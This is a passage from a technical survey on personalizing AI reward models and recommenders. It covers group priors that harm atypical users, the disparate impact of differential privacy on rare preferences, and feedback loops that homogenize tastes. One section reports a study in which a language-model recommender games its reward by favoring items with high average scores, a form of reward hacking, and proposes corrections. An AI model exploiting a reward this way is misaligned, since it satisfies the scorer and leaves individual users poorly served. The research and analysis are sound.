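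People's tastes may still differ despite the failure of past ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated that the value participants place on length averages 0.23 on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these values follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses when other measured features are equal. But estimates from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of only about 0.02 across features. Simulations in which people differed by the estimated amounts gave similarly low correlations, so real differences in taste could go undetected in short records. This supports the view that PRISM has too few choices per user, though the evidence depends on one statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it.

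### Groups that do worse when they supply their attributes

A group prior can also hurt an entire group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea. Adding sex and age group reduced its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups are small, so the increases amount to only about three more errors among the women and one or two among the men, but the researchers report the same pattern on test data.

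One proposed minimum standard for using group attributes is that each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without the attributes, and no group should do better by claiming to be another group. On four of six clinical datasets, adding attributes to a simple model in the usual way led to a statistically significant violation for at least one group, measured by error rate.

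One cause is that the model adds separate adjustments for age and sex, even when their combined effect differs from the sum of the two. If young people and women each have a higher risk on average, the model predicts an especially high risk for young women, which may be wrong. As with a limited shared basis, training on a pooled loss leaves this error in place if the adjustments improve predictions enough for larger groups.

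The simplest remedy is to train a second model without the attributes, compare the two models for every group, and use the second for groups that the attributes harm. In a study of deaths among patients with kidney injury, adding sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The remedy removed this harm. Training a separate model for each group sometimes worked better, but in one dataset it increased errors for HIV-positive patients over 30. The standard also covers only group averages, so older users as a group could benefit from a group prior while the old user with no preference about length still does worse.

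### Stereotypes, sensitive data and inferred attributes

Demographic attributes are most attractive for new users because they are available before any feedback, but a system that relies on them may treat group members as more alike than they are. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used language models to simulate people's answers about retirement. When the simulated people's profiles contained only demographics, their answers varied too little within each group. Adding real survey answers to the profiles increased this variation.

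In the shrinkage formula, a stereotype of this kind is a value of W that is too low. Suppose T is 1, the true W is 0.9 and v is 1. The average error is 0.50 with the population prior and 0.47 with a group prior that uses the correct W. If the system assumes that W is 0.3, it gives users' own choices too little weight, and the error rises to 0.59. This is worse than ignoring the group and using the population prior, even though the group means are correct.

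Attributes may also be sensitive. EU data protection law restricts the use of certain personal information, including race, religion, health and political opinions. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that people disclose such information because they expect better predictions, so a group that gets worse predictions has good reason to withhold it. They suggest asking for sensitive attributes only if doing so demonstrably helps.

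A system can instead infer attributes from a name or writing style, but wrong inferences can make its predictions less accurate. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) studied predictions of where people would go next. Giving the model people's real attributes produced no detectable improvement, even when it had no record of their movements, but substituting someone else's profile lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0%. Predicting locations is very different from choosing between chatbot responses, but the result shows that attributes can strongly affect a model's predictions without improving them.

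How a model learns an attribute can matter too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) measured a difference on one dataset between users aged 35–54 and those over 55 of 0.009 when users stated their age, but −0.019 when human chat histories suggested it. Both differences are tiny, but they have opposite signs, so an inferred age may not have the same effect as a stated one.

### How quickly choices should take over

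The value of attributes can be expressed as a number of choices. Let h be the share of the stable differences between users that attributes explain, and s the noise variance of one choice. Before any feedback, a group prior has an average error of T(1 − h). A system that starts from the population mean reaches the same error after

n = (s/T) · h/(1 − h)

choices. The table uses s = 4, and its last row uses the share of variance explained in the presidential vote.

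| Share explained by attributes | Choices they are worth if T = 1 | Choices they are worth if T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 72% | 10 | 41 |

The same formula works for ratings. With Raj's estimates of how much baselines vary and how noisy ratings are, knowing a PRISM rater's gender is worth less than a tenth of one rating.

A system can keep using the group mean after it sees a user's choices, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If attributes explain 10% of the differences and T is 1, the group prior lowers the average squared error by 0.10 before any choices, by 0.026 after four and by 0.005 after fifteen, when dropping the attributes would increase the error by only about 2%. For most questions about style, a developer could drop demographics after a handful of choices or not use them at all. Where attributes explain much more, as with voting,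 the most accurate system on average would rely on them for longer, which would also prolong the harm to people who are atypical of their group.

A direct question is often a better starting point. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings. The effect was modest, but unlike a group mean, such a request comes from the user. The answer to a single question, "Do you prefer short or detailed answers?", can be just as informative when a new user is unlike others of the same age or gender.

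## Experiments on privacy noise and users with rare preferences

A person's choices between chatbot answers can reveal private facts, such as how much risk an investor is willing to take. Developers can hide any one person's contribution by adding random noise during training, but the noise tends to obscure rare preferences before common ones. Atypical users may therefore lose more from privacy protection than typical users.

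### How much a private model can learn from a few people

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it at the level of a user. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one user's data. A training procedure M is private if, for every set O of possible models,

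P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. The term δ, often about one in a million, allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. At ε = 0.1, ignoring δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most 11% more likely.

When δ is zero, changing the data of k users multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(kε), because the limit applies once for each user. Suppose ε is 0.5 and training on Anas alone has a 1% chance of producing a basis function for brevity. Replacing two Anas with Bens can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, replacing four to 7.4%, and replacing eight to 55%. So no algorithm with this guarantee can reliably learn a taste that only two or four people share.

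This limit depends on the number of people who share a taste, not their percentage of users. One percent of users is ten people in a study of 1,000 but 10,000 people in a service with a million users, and the privacy guarantee hardly restricts what a model can learn from 10,000 people. The limit is also loose when ε is large. At ε = 8, one person's data could make an outcome almost 3,000 times more likely, so any loss for people with rare tastes comes from the training algorithm rather than the guarantee.

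Privacy noise barely affects a population mean but can badly distort the mean of a small group. If score differences lie between −3 and 3, changing one user's value moves the average of k users by at most 6/k. The standard method at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5/k, which is 0.0085 for 1,000 users and 0.85 for ten.

### Clipping and noise

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that private training can cost rare groups much more accuracy than common ones. They studied the usual algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which repeats four steps:

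1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute each one's gradient, which gives the direction and size of its pull on the model's parameters.
2. Clip the gradients, by shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit to that limit.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the model and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

For privacy at the level of a user, the algorithm clips each user's whole contribution instead of each example's.

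Clipping alone can move a reward model toward the majority. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each choice pulls on the score difference with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that choice. Suppose nine users choose a detailed answer and one chooses a short one. Without clipping, training settles at a 90% prediction for the detailed answer, where nine pulls of 0.1 balance one pull of 0.9. If clipping limits each pull to 0.3, the pulls don't balance until the prediction reaches 97%.

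Noise then hides more of what remains of a rare pattern, because fewer examples support it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to recognize handwritten digits after removing all but 500 of the images of the digit 8. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of a common digit, and the noise was the same for both. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with either clipping or noise alone, and 77% with both. For the digit 2, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. But rarity isn't the only factor. In a test with wildlife photographs, the private model still did well on reptiles, a fairly uncommon class.

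In their closest test of user-level privacy, they trained a shared model on data from 80,000 Reddit users to predict the next word. The algorithm clipped each user's whole update to the model and added noise to the total. The private and ordinary models had similar overall accuracy, about 18%, but the private model did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did much better for people with tiny vocabularies, because it mostly predicted very common words. For the largest vocabularies, the two models were about equally accurate. The privacy guarantee was weak, with ε above their target of 10.

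*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes this unequal effect to misaligned gradients. Shortening some gradients more than others changes the direction of their sum, as it did with the ten users. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) reduce the effect by adjusting each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts it, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

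*Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that more privacy doesn't always widen the accuracy gap between groups. It also found that a lower clipping limit can delay the widening because it reduces the noise. But a lower limit can also worsen the bias from clipping. In the example with ten users, a limit of 0.1 raises the prediction for the detailed answer to 99%.

### Why rare examples need memorizing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect privacy to harm rare groups. Here, a model memorizes an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not otherwise. Many datasets contain a long tail of types that each appear only once. The single example of a type may represent something that will recur or an oddity that almost never will. The learner can't distinguish the two, so it has to memorize both to get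 the recurring types right.

Feldman calculates the effect on error of not fitting rare examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. Failing to fit them raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with a best achievable error of about 15% when there are ten possible labels. Differential privacy for single examples directly limits how much a model can memorize them. If a model would guess an example's label correctly 10% of the time without training on it, training on it can raise this to at most 27% at ε = 1.

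A lone user with Ben's tastes presents a similar problem, because the system can't tell whether future users will share those tastes or whether he clicked carelessly. But people's preferences are noisier than the labels in most image datasets. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, failing to memorize a label adds less error when that label is only slightly more likely to be right than the alternatives. If a person picks one of two options 60% of the time, the margin is 20 percentage points, and ignoring that one choice adds fairly little error.

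*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) similarly warns that memorization can hurt when the noise rate is high and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can also help a model handle new cases by combining rare features it has memorized.

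### Recommenders with privacy noise

Recommender studies are closer to personalized reward models because they measure how noise affects recommendations based on individual tastes. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) added noise to film ratings from MovieLens, music listening data from LastFM and grocery ratings from Amazon, then trained three recommender models on each dataset. Their method keeps each recorded like with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and turns a sampled non-like into a false like with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). They tested ε from 0.01 to 5.

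At ε = 1, these probabilities are 73% and 27%. If false likes fall evenly across the grocery items, an item with 300 fans in the training data keeps about 219 of them and gains about two false ones. An item with three fans keeps about two and also gains about two, so roughly half of its apparent fans are noise.

At ε = 0.1, recall (the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the top ten recommendations) fell by at least 37% for films, 48% for music and 57% for groceries. The researchers also measured popularity lift, or how much more popular the recommended items are than the items a user normally chooses. A lift of 1 means the recommended items are twice as popular. The table shows the lift for groceries with no noise, with ε = 1 and with ε = 0.1. It compares the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular items in their records to the fifth with the largest.

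| Model | Users who prefer unpopular items | Users who prefer popular items |
|---|---|---|
| ENMF (matrix factorization) | 1.41 → 1.57 → 4.97 | 0.08 → 0.15 → 1.24 |
| LightGCN (graph network) | 1.83 → 3.10 → 4.52 | 0.71 → 1.27 → 1.56 |
| MultVAE (variational autoencoder) | 1.39 → 6.04 → 7.53 | 0.23 → 2.03 → 2.32 |

The gap widens partly because of how lift is calculated, since recommending a popular item produces a larger lift for someone who usually chooses obscure ones. It is fairer to compare the popularity of each group's recommendations with and without noise. With ENMF at ε = 0.1, this popularity rose 2.5-fold for users who prefer unpopular items and 2.1-fold for those who prefer popular ones. With MultVAE at the same ε, it rose 3.6-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively. Noise still affected users with unpopular tastes more, but by a smaller margin than the lifts suggest. The one exception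 was MultVAE on the music data, where these users had the lower lift.

In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, Parsarad and Wagner (2025) compared this kind of noise in the data with DP-SGD, using four models on MovieLens and Yelp business reviews. They call users "niche" if less than half of the items they rated are among the most popular fifth of items, "blockbuster" if more than 85% are, and "diverse" otherwise.

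Some models had acceptable settings. With DP-SGD, neural collaborative filtering (NCF) lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at an ε of about 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored about 0.6 on MovieLens even at an ε of about 0.1. Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) scored about 0.4 on both datasets for ε between 1 and 10. The variational autoencoder had no acceptable setting on the sparse Yelp data, but it ranked items poorly there even without privacy noise.

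Settings that are acceptable on average can still serve niche users badly. Under DP-SGD, NCF scored about 0.7 for diverse users, but for niche users it scored only about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp. On Yelp, NCF was also much worse than the other models at matching the mix of businesses in users' histories, especially for niche users. Some of these gaps probably exist without privacy noise. BPR and a matrix factorization model provide more direct evidence of harm, since their accuracy dropped more under privacy, especially for niche users.

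The two studies disagree about popularity bias. In Parsarad and Wagner's tests, strong DP-SGD noise often made recommendations less popular than users' usual items, apparently because the models could no longer tell popular items from unpopular ones. This helped niche users little, because the models ranked unpopular items poorly at every privacy level. Adding noise to the data barely changed popularity lift, even though Parsarad and Wagner calculated it with the same formula as Müllner and colleagues. The studies used different models and prepared their data differently, which may explain the disagreement.

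Both studies protect single interactions rather than whole users. The average person in the grocery data has about 22 interactions, so ε = 1 for each interaction guarantees only ε = 22 for that person's whole record. Protecting whole users at the same ε would generally require more noise.

### Private reward models

No one appears to have measured whether privacy noise in a personalized reward model harms users with rare preferences more than other users. Researchers studying private reward models have mostly trained one model for everyone.

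The simplest way to protect people's choices is to flip some of them at random. A guarantee of ε = 1 for all fifteen of a user's choices together requires ε = 1/15 for each one, so each choice keeps its true value only 51.7% of the time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues show that the error bound for this method grows with the square root of the number of choices per user, so collecting more feedback from the same people makes the bound worse.

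Their alternative averages each user's gradients, removes outliers and adds noise according to how closely the remaining gradients agree. It outperformed other user-level methods on sentiment generation and summarization. But removing outliers could be a problem for atypical users like Ben, whose average gradient may be an outlier when most users are like Ana.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only to the reward model and then derive the language model's behavior from it. Their method outperformed earlier private methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. But this result is for overall performance, which could improve while users with rare preferences do worse.

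Researchers could run a direct test on simulated users with known support rates. They would train the shared basis at several privacy levels, fit each user's weights and check whether accuracy falls fastest for users with the lowest support rates as noise increases. A null result would be harder to interpret with real raters, because noise can't remove individual preferences that the model never detected.

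### A private prior with adaptation on the user's device

Differential privacy can let Ben's scores depend on his own data if the guarantee limits only how much his data affect what other people receive. A developer can train the shared basis and starting weights with differential privacy and send them to Ben's phone. The phone then fits his personal weights to his own choices, without clipping or noise, and keeps the result. Nothing the phone does with the shared model can weaken the guarantee for the people whose data trained it.

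The noise in the starting guess has less effect as Ben makes more choices. Suppose the shrinkage target has privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.85, as in the average over ten users. Before Ben makes any choices, the privacy noise adds 0.72 to the expected squared error of his estimate. After fifteen choices, with T = 1 and a noise variance of 4 per choice, it adds only 0.03.

Local fitting can't supply a basis function that privacy noise kept the system from learning, however many choices Ben makes. Developers could add some functions that need no private data, such as a word count, but they would have to anticipate the relevant tastes.

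Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, test something close to the local half of this design. Each client, which stands for a user's device, keeps its choice data local and trains a version of VPL's latent vector on it. The client sends the server its model updates and the mean and variance of its vector. Other clients receive the means and variances, and each builds its own prior from them, learning to give more weight to similar clients. A minority user's prior can therefore come mostly from other minority users. A second loss separates the different types of preference.

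In the main experiment, half of the clients had only helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and half had only harmlessness comparisons. A separate test added new clients, which inferred a latent vector from their own data without changing the shared model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to those of an untrained baseline.

| Method | Helpfulness, existing → new clients | Harmlessness, existing → new clients |
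|---|---|---|
| VPL with a fixed prior | 56.2% → 49.3% | 83.8% → 75.2% |
| Prior built from other clients | 65.3% → 63.2% | 94.3% → 91.2% |

The method also performed fairly well when one type of client was less common. As the share of clients that preferred harmlessness fell from 80% to 20%, the harmlessness win rate fell from 90.3% to 87.2%, compared with a drop from 78.2% to 70.2% for a method that doesn't personalize. But the test had only ten clients, and each evaluation used at most 30 samples, so a difference of three points is weak evidence. The system also assumed exactly two types of preference, so it might assign a client with a third type to one of those two.

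Koo and colleagues keep the raw choices on each device but don't add differential privacy. The summaries that leave the device can reveal what a user prefers, especially if the latent vectors separate the types well. The server also uses these vectors to train the final language model, so personalization isn't fully local.

Adding user-level privacy would require a different prior, because each component of the current one describes a single client, and user-level privacy has to hide that information. The components could instead describe groups of clients, but each group would have to be large enough for its average to remain useful after noise is added. Users with very rare tastes would then have to start from the prior of a larger group whose tastes differ from theirs.

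## Feedback loops between personalized outputs and the preferences they learn from

The calculations so far assume that a user's tastes stay the same while a model learns them. In a deployed system, the model's responses can affect the choices that train it later. If a model starts by giving Ben answers that suit the majority, his later choices may seem to confirm that he likes them.

This can happen through three loops, which are easy to confuse because each can make users' records look more alike:

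- Limited exposure: users can choose only among the responses they see.
- Changing tastes: users come to like what they often see.
- Re-estimation: developers retrain the population prior on choices that the other two loops have already affected.

Limited exposure is a more serious problem for a recommender trained on clicks than for a reward model trained on comparisons. A click on a popular film may reflect taste or just a lack of alternatives. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes simulations in which learning from such clicks makes popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so. A comparison records both responses the user was offered, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts only the choice between those two. But if both are long, Ben's choice reveals little about his taste for short answers. Halving the difference in length between two responses cuts the information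 about a mild taste for length to roughly a quarter, which roughly quadruples the noise variance v. If v started equal to T, the variance of true tastes between users, Ben's data weight w would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2.

A re-estimated prior also depends on who uses the system. In a simulated recommender from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), new users were more likely to come from whichever of two groups was larger. One group fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 8.9%. A prior can therefore come to represent mainly one group even if neither began as a clear majority.

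### A toy model of converging tastes

Suppose a user's taste lies at distance d from the population mean. On average, the system serves this user a response that suits a taste of w·d, where w is the data weight T/(T + v). Each round, the user's taste moves a tenth of the way toward that response:

new d = d + 0.1(w·d − d) = d · [1 − 0.1(1 − w)]

With T = v = 1, w is 0.5 and every deviation shrinks by 5%, so the standard deviation of tastes falls from 1 to 0.95. The developer then re-estimates T as 0.95², or 0.90. This lowers w to 0.47, so deviations shrink by a larger percentage in the next round. The standard deviation falls to 0.90 and 0.85 in the next two rounds. It is 0.52 after ten rounds and 0.21 after twenty, when w is 0.04.

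Meanwhile, the system's estimates become more accurate. Their average squared error, w·v, falls from 0.50 to 0.22 in ten rounds because people with similar tastes are easy to predict. A developer who tracked only prediction error would think personalization was improving.

The rate of a tenth is an assumed value, chosen for illustration. The model also omits noise in the responses served, which would slow convergence slightly. The table shows the effect of changing one of the other assumptions.

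| Change to the model | Spread after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | Falls toward 0 |
| The developer never re-estimates T, so w stays at 0.5 | 0.36 | Falls toward 0 |
| Records grow, so v falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 0.71 | Falls toward 0 over hundreds of rounds |
| Each round, tastes also move a tenth of the way back to where they started | 0.60 | Settles at 0.57 |
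| Tastes don't respond to what the system serves | 1.00 | Stays at 1 |

Longer records delay the collapse but don't prevent it, because tastes keep moving as long as w is below 1. The collapse stops only if tastes don't respond to the system or if something, such as friends, habits or other sources of information, keeps pulling them back.

### Simulated recommenders

Users can behave more alike even when their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each picked one item per round, with ten new items added each round. Users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, but the simulation gave less weight to items lower in the recommended list, so an item in tenth place counted for only 16% of its known value.

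The researchers compared four recommenders with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. The four relied on popularity, item content, friends' choices or matrix factorization, which describes users by a few shared factors. When the researchers trained each system only once, similar users' choices briefly became more alike, then returned to the level seen with ideal recommendations. When they retrained the systems in each of 90 rounds, all four made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations did, and this excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in value to users.

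The losses were unequal, and users who got less value than they would have from ideal recommendations also tended to make choices unusually close to those of their most similar user. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes are poorly described by a few factors may lose the most, as with users whose tastes lie outside a shared basis. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and a poor fit could cause both the lost value and the similarity. In their preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence made users less alike and increased the value they received.

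In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) used a million real film ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, adding some of the recommended films to users' records after each round. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the mix of genres in women's records moved toward the whole population's initial mix, which men's ratings dominated. Women's records also moved further from their starting points than men's did.

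This is weaker evidence of harm to atypical users than it seems. Women were the minority in this experiment, but many of them may have had common tastes. They also had fewer ratings each, an average of 144 against 174 for men, so adding the same number of films would change their records more even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well. More importantly, the simulation assumes that people go along with the recommender, since simulated users accepted films according to their place on the list, whether or not they would like them. Mansoury and colleagues note that it measures changes in recorded tastes, not in true ones.

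### Lock-in with one shared model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop that changes people's beliefs rather than their tastes. Everyone uses the same AI model. In their mathematical model, users make noisy observations of some quantity, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

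Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that users give to the AI's. With N − 1 users and one AI, the group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in happens if both weights are above 0.1. With a separate AI for each user, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the weights must exceed 1. Full personalization would therefore make lock-in much less likely at the same levels of trust. Qiu and colleagues, however, argue that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. A personalized model with a shared prior would fall between a single shared AI and fully separate ones, since it learns from both the user and everyone else.

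The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about one of four controversial topics. The authority had access only to the group's beliefs. On every topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average belief moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, so although the feedback loop in the toy model leads to the original average, other loops can lead away from it. But simulated people may be easier to persuade than real people.

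Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in messages from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. Over about a year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study, as one would expect if each new version fed users' earlier ideas back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

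### Training on the part of a reward that everyone shares

Recommendations can also become more alike during a single round of training, before any user responds. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend Amazon products. A separate, fixed collaborative-filtering model scored each recommendation for the specific user, and the language model learned to get high scores.

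The researchers split each score into two parts:

score(u, i) = mean score of item i across users + user u's deviation from that mean

An item's mean is the same for every user, so a language model can raise its reward for all users by recommending items with high means. Learning the deviations requires learning something different about each user, which is probably harder. GRPO, the training method, doesn't remove the shared part, because it cancels out differences between users but not differences between items. The cluster baselines in P-GRPO wouldn't cancel out the item differences either.

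Li and colleagues propose two corrections. Centering subtracts an item's mean score across users from each user's score. Suppose a popular shampoo has a mean of 5 and a specialist hair oil has a mean of 2, and one user's scores for them are 5.2 and 4. The shampoo has the higher original score, but the centered scores are 0.2 for the shampoo and 2 for the oil, so the oil now ranks first. Standardization also divides the centered score by the standard deviation of the item's scores across users, so that items with widely varying scores don't dominate.

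The table shows how many products the language model ranked first for at least one user. It also shows the hit rate, which is how often the model ranked a user's next purchase in that user's top ten, for purchases of medium popularity.

| Training reward | Beauty: products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,317 | 3.5% | 840 | 1.2% |
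| Original score | 837 | 3.2% | 169 | 0.5% |
| Item mean only | 32 | not reported | 15 | not reported |
| Centered score | 1,830 | 3.9% | 699 | 1.1% |
| Standardized score | 1,915 | 4.0% | 1,652 | 1.5% |

When the scoring model ranked the products itself, its top choices across users included 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products. So training on a reward model that distinguishes between users can still produce a language model that hardly does. Variety fell similarly with three other scoring models, and a tenfold increase in the penalty for departing from the original language model barely helped.

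Overall accuracy can hide this problem. On the beauty data, training on the original score lowered the hit rate for all users only from 8.5% to 8.4%. The corrections lowered it further, to 8.1% and 8.2%, but raised it on the sports data. Removing only half of each item's mean ranked 1,349 different beauty products first, with a hit rate of 8.5%, so a partial correction may be a better compromise.

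The same weakness could affect personalized chatbots, whose rewards also have a part common to all users. Centering would be riskier there, because the common part includes qualities such as being correct. Suppose a correct answer has a mean reward of 3, a wrong one has −3, and Ben likes the wrong one slightly more than most people do. A fully centered reward subtracts these means, so it would favor the wrong answer. A developer could instead center only the part of the reward that reflects taste, such as length or tone, if it can be separated from the rest.

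### What deployed recommenders show

Field data are less alarming than the simulations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements lowered a standard measure of concentration by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, and viewing time rose by 0.37%.

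Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model much like shrinkage. When the system has weak evidence of a viewer's taste, it defaults to popular titles. Better algorithms extract more information from the same data, which acts like an increase in w. But the gains went mainly to titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity, and the less popular half barely gained. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which used Netflix data, also found that personalization increased viewing most for moderately popular titles.

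A viewer with very unusual tastes may therefore have gained little, but the experiment can't confirm this because it grouped results by title instead of by type of viewer. It also compared two personalized systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalization itself. All of the researchers worked at Netflix.

In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) analyzed a year of listening by about 9,000 users of the music service Deezer. They found that recommendations were associated with more varied listening for some users and less varied listening for others. The study looked at how much people relied on their own searches, algorithms or editors, not at how unusual their tastes were. No field study seems to have tracked people with rare tastes separately, so the simulated losses for such users remain untested on deployed systems.

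Researchers can use test accounts with known interests to see how a recommender responds. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) found that videos matching an account's interests soon made up about 60–80% of its feed. When accounts had both neutral and polarizing interests, their feeds moved strongly toward the neutral ones for topics such as climate change and vaccines, but political videos kept a large share for US politics. The shift toward neutral videos could reflect TikTok's rules on misinformation as much as any pull toward popular content.

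### Personalization can make users less alike

In a Spotify experiment, personalization increased the differences between users. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, one group saw ten podcasts chosen from their music history and demographics. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of each user's age, gender and country, which is close to using a group prior with no individual data.

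Personalized recommendations increased the number of podcast streams by 29%. Among people who streamed podcasts, the diversity score for the categories each person listened to was 11.5% lower, while differences between people grew by 6%. Even imperfect personalization can make users' listening differ more than it would if everyone in a group got the same recommendations.

This doesn't contradict the toy model, which starts from people's own tastes rather than from a system that treats them alike. Personalization with a w of 0.5 gives users more varied responses than a w of 0, but less varied than they would choose for themselves. Tastes could also spread apart if the system exaggerated them. If it served 1.2·d instead of w·d, every deviation would grow by 2% per round.

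The effect of recommendations on variety also depends on whether variety is measured within each person's consumption or across the population. Holtz and colleagues describe four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads them all to consume A and B. Each person's consumption is then more varied, but all four consume the same items. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) with roughly this result, in which recommendations left individual variety the same or higher but lowered variety across the population.

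### Changed tastes or mismeasured ones

If users' records converge, their tastes may have changed, or the records may have become less accurate while their tastes stayed the same. Showing users more varied responses can help correct inaccurate records, but if a user has come to like long answers, better data will only confirm that preference.

The Spotify experiment gives a partial answer because people could also find podcasts outside the personalized part of the app. There, differences between users rose only from 0.769 to 0.772 on the researchers' scale, which wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the larger differences came mostly from what people were shown. Individual listening did become about 3% less varied outside the personalized part, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. But some people may have used their library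 or the search bar to return to a podcast they had first seen recommended. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is a short time for tastes to change.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to a personalized or an unpersonalized chatbot for several months. Before and after, everyone would judge the same pairs of responses, which neither chatbot had selected. The two explanations predict different results:

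| Test | Tastes changed | Tastes mismeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between the fixed pairs | Move toward what the chatbot served | Stay about the same |
| Behavior after personalization ends | Returns slowly or not at all | Returns quickly once other responses are available |
| A new estimate from randomly chosen responses | Close to the recent estimate | Close to the estimate from before the experiment |

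The unpersonalized group is needed because people often reverse their choices for no lasting reason. Suppose users like Ben pick the short answer 75% of the time, and personalization lowers this to 70%. If each user compares fifteen pairs before and fifteen after, an experiment would need about 160 such users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they make up 5% of users, researchers would have to recruit about 3,200 people per group. If researchers identified these users by their first fifteen choices, they would also include some who had chosen short answers by luck. Both groups would then seem to move toward the majority, so only the difference between the groups would be evidence of changed tastes.

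## Anchoring to a developer default or to the population mean

The shrinkage formula works with any target. The population mean is the usual choice because it gives the lowest total error, but a developer could instead pull the estimate for every new user toward a fixed setting, such as answers of moderate length. Such a target is a developer default, the behavior a developer chooses for users it knows nothing about.

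### The cost of moving the target

For a user with true preference θ, data weight w and noise variance v, a target t gives an expected squared error of the same form as before:

w²v + (1 − w)²(θ − t)²

Across N users with mean m and variance T, the squared distances from the target add up to N·T + N·(m − t)². Moving the target from m to a default c therefore adds

N · (1 − w)² · (m − c)²

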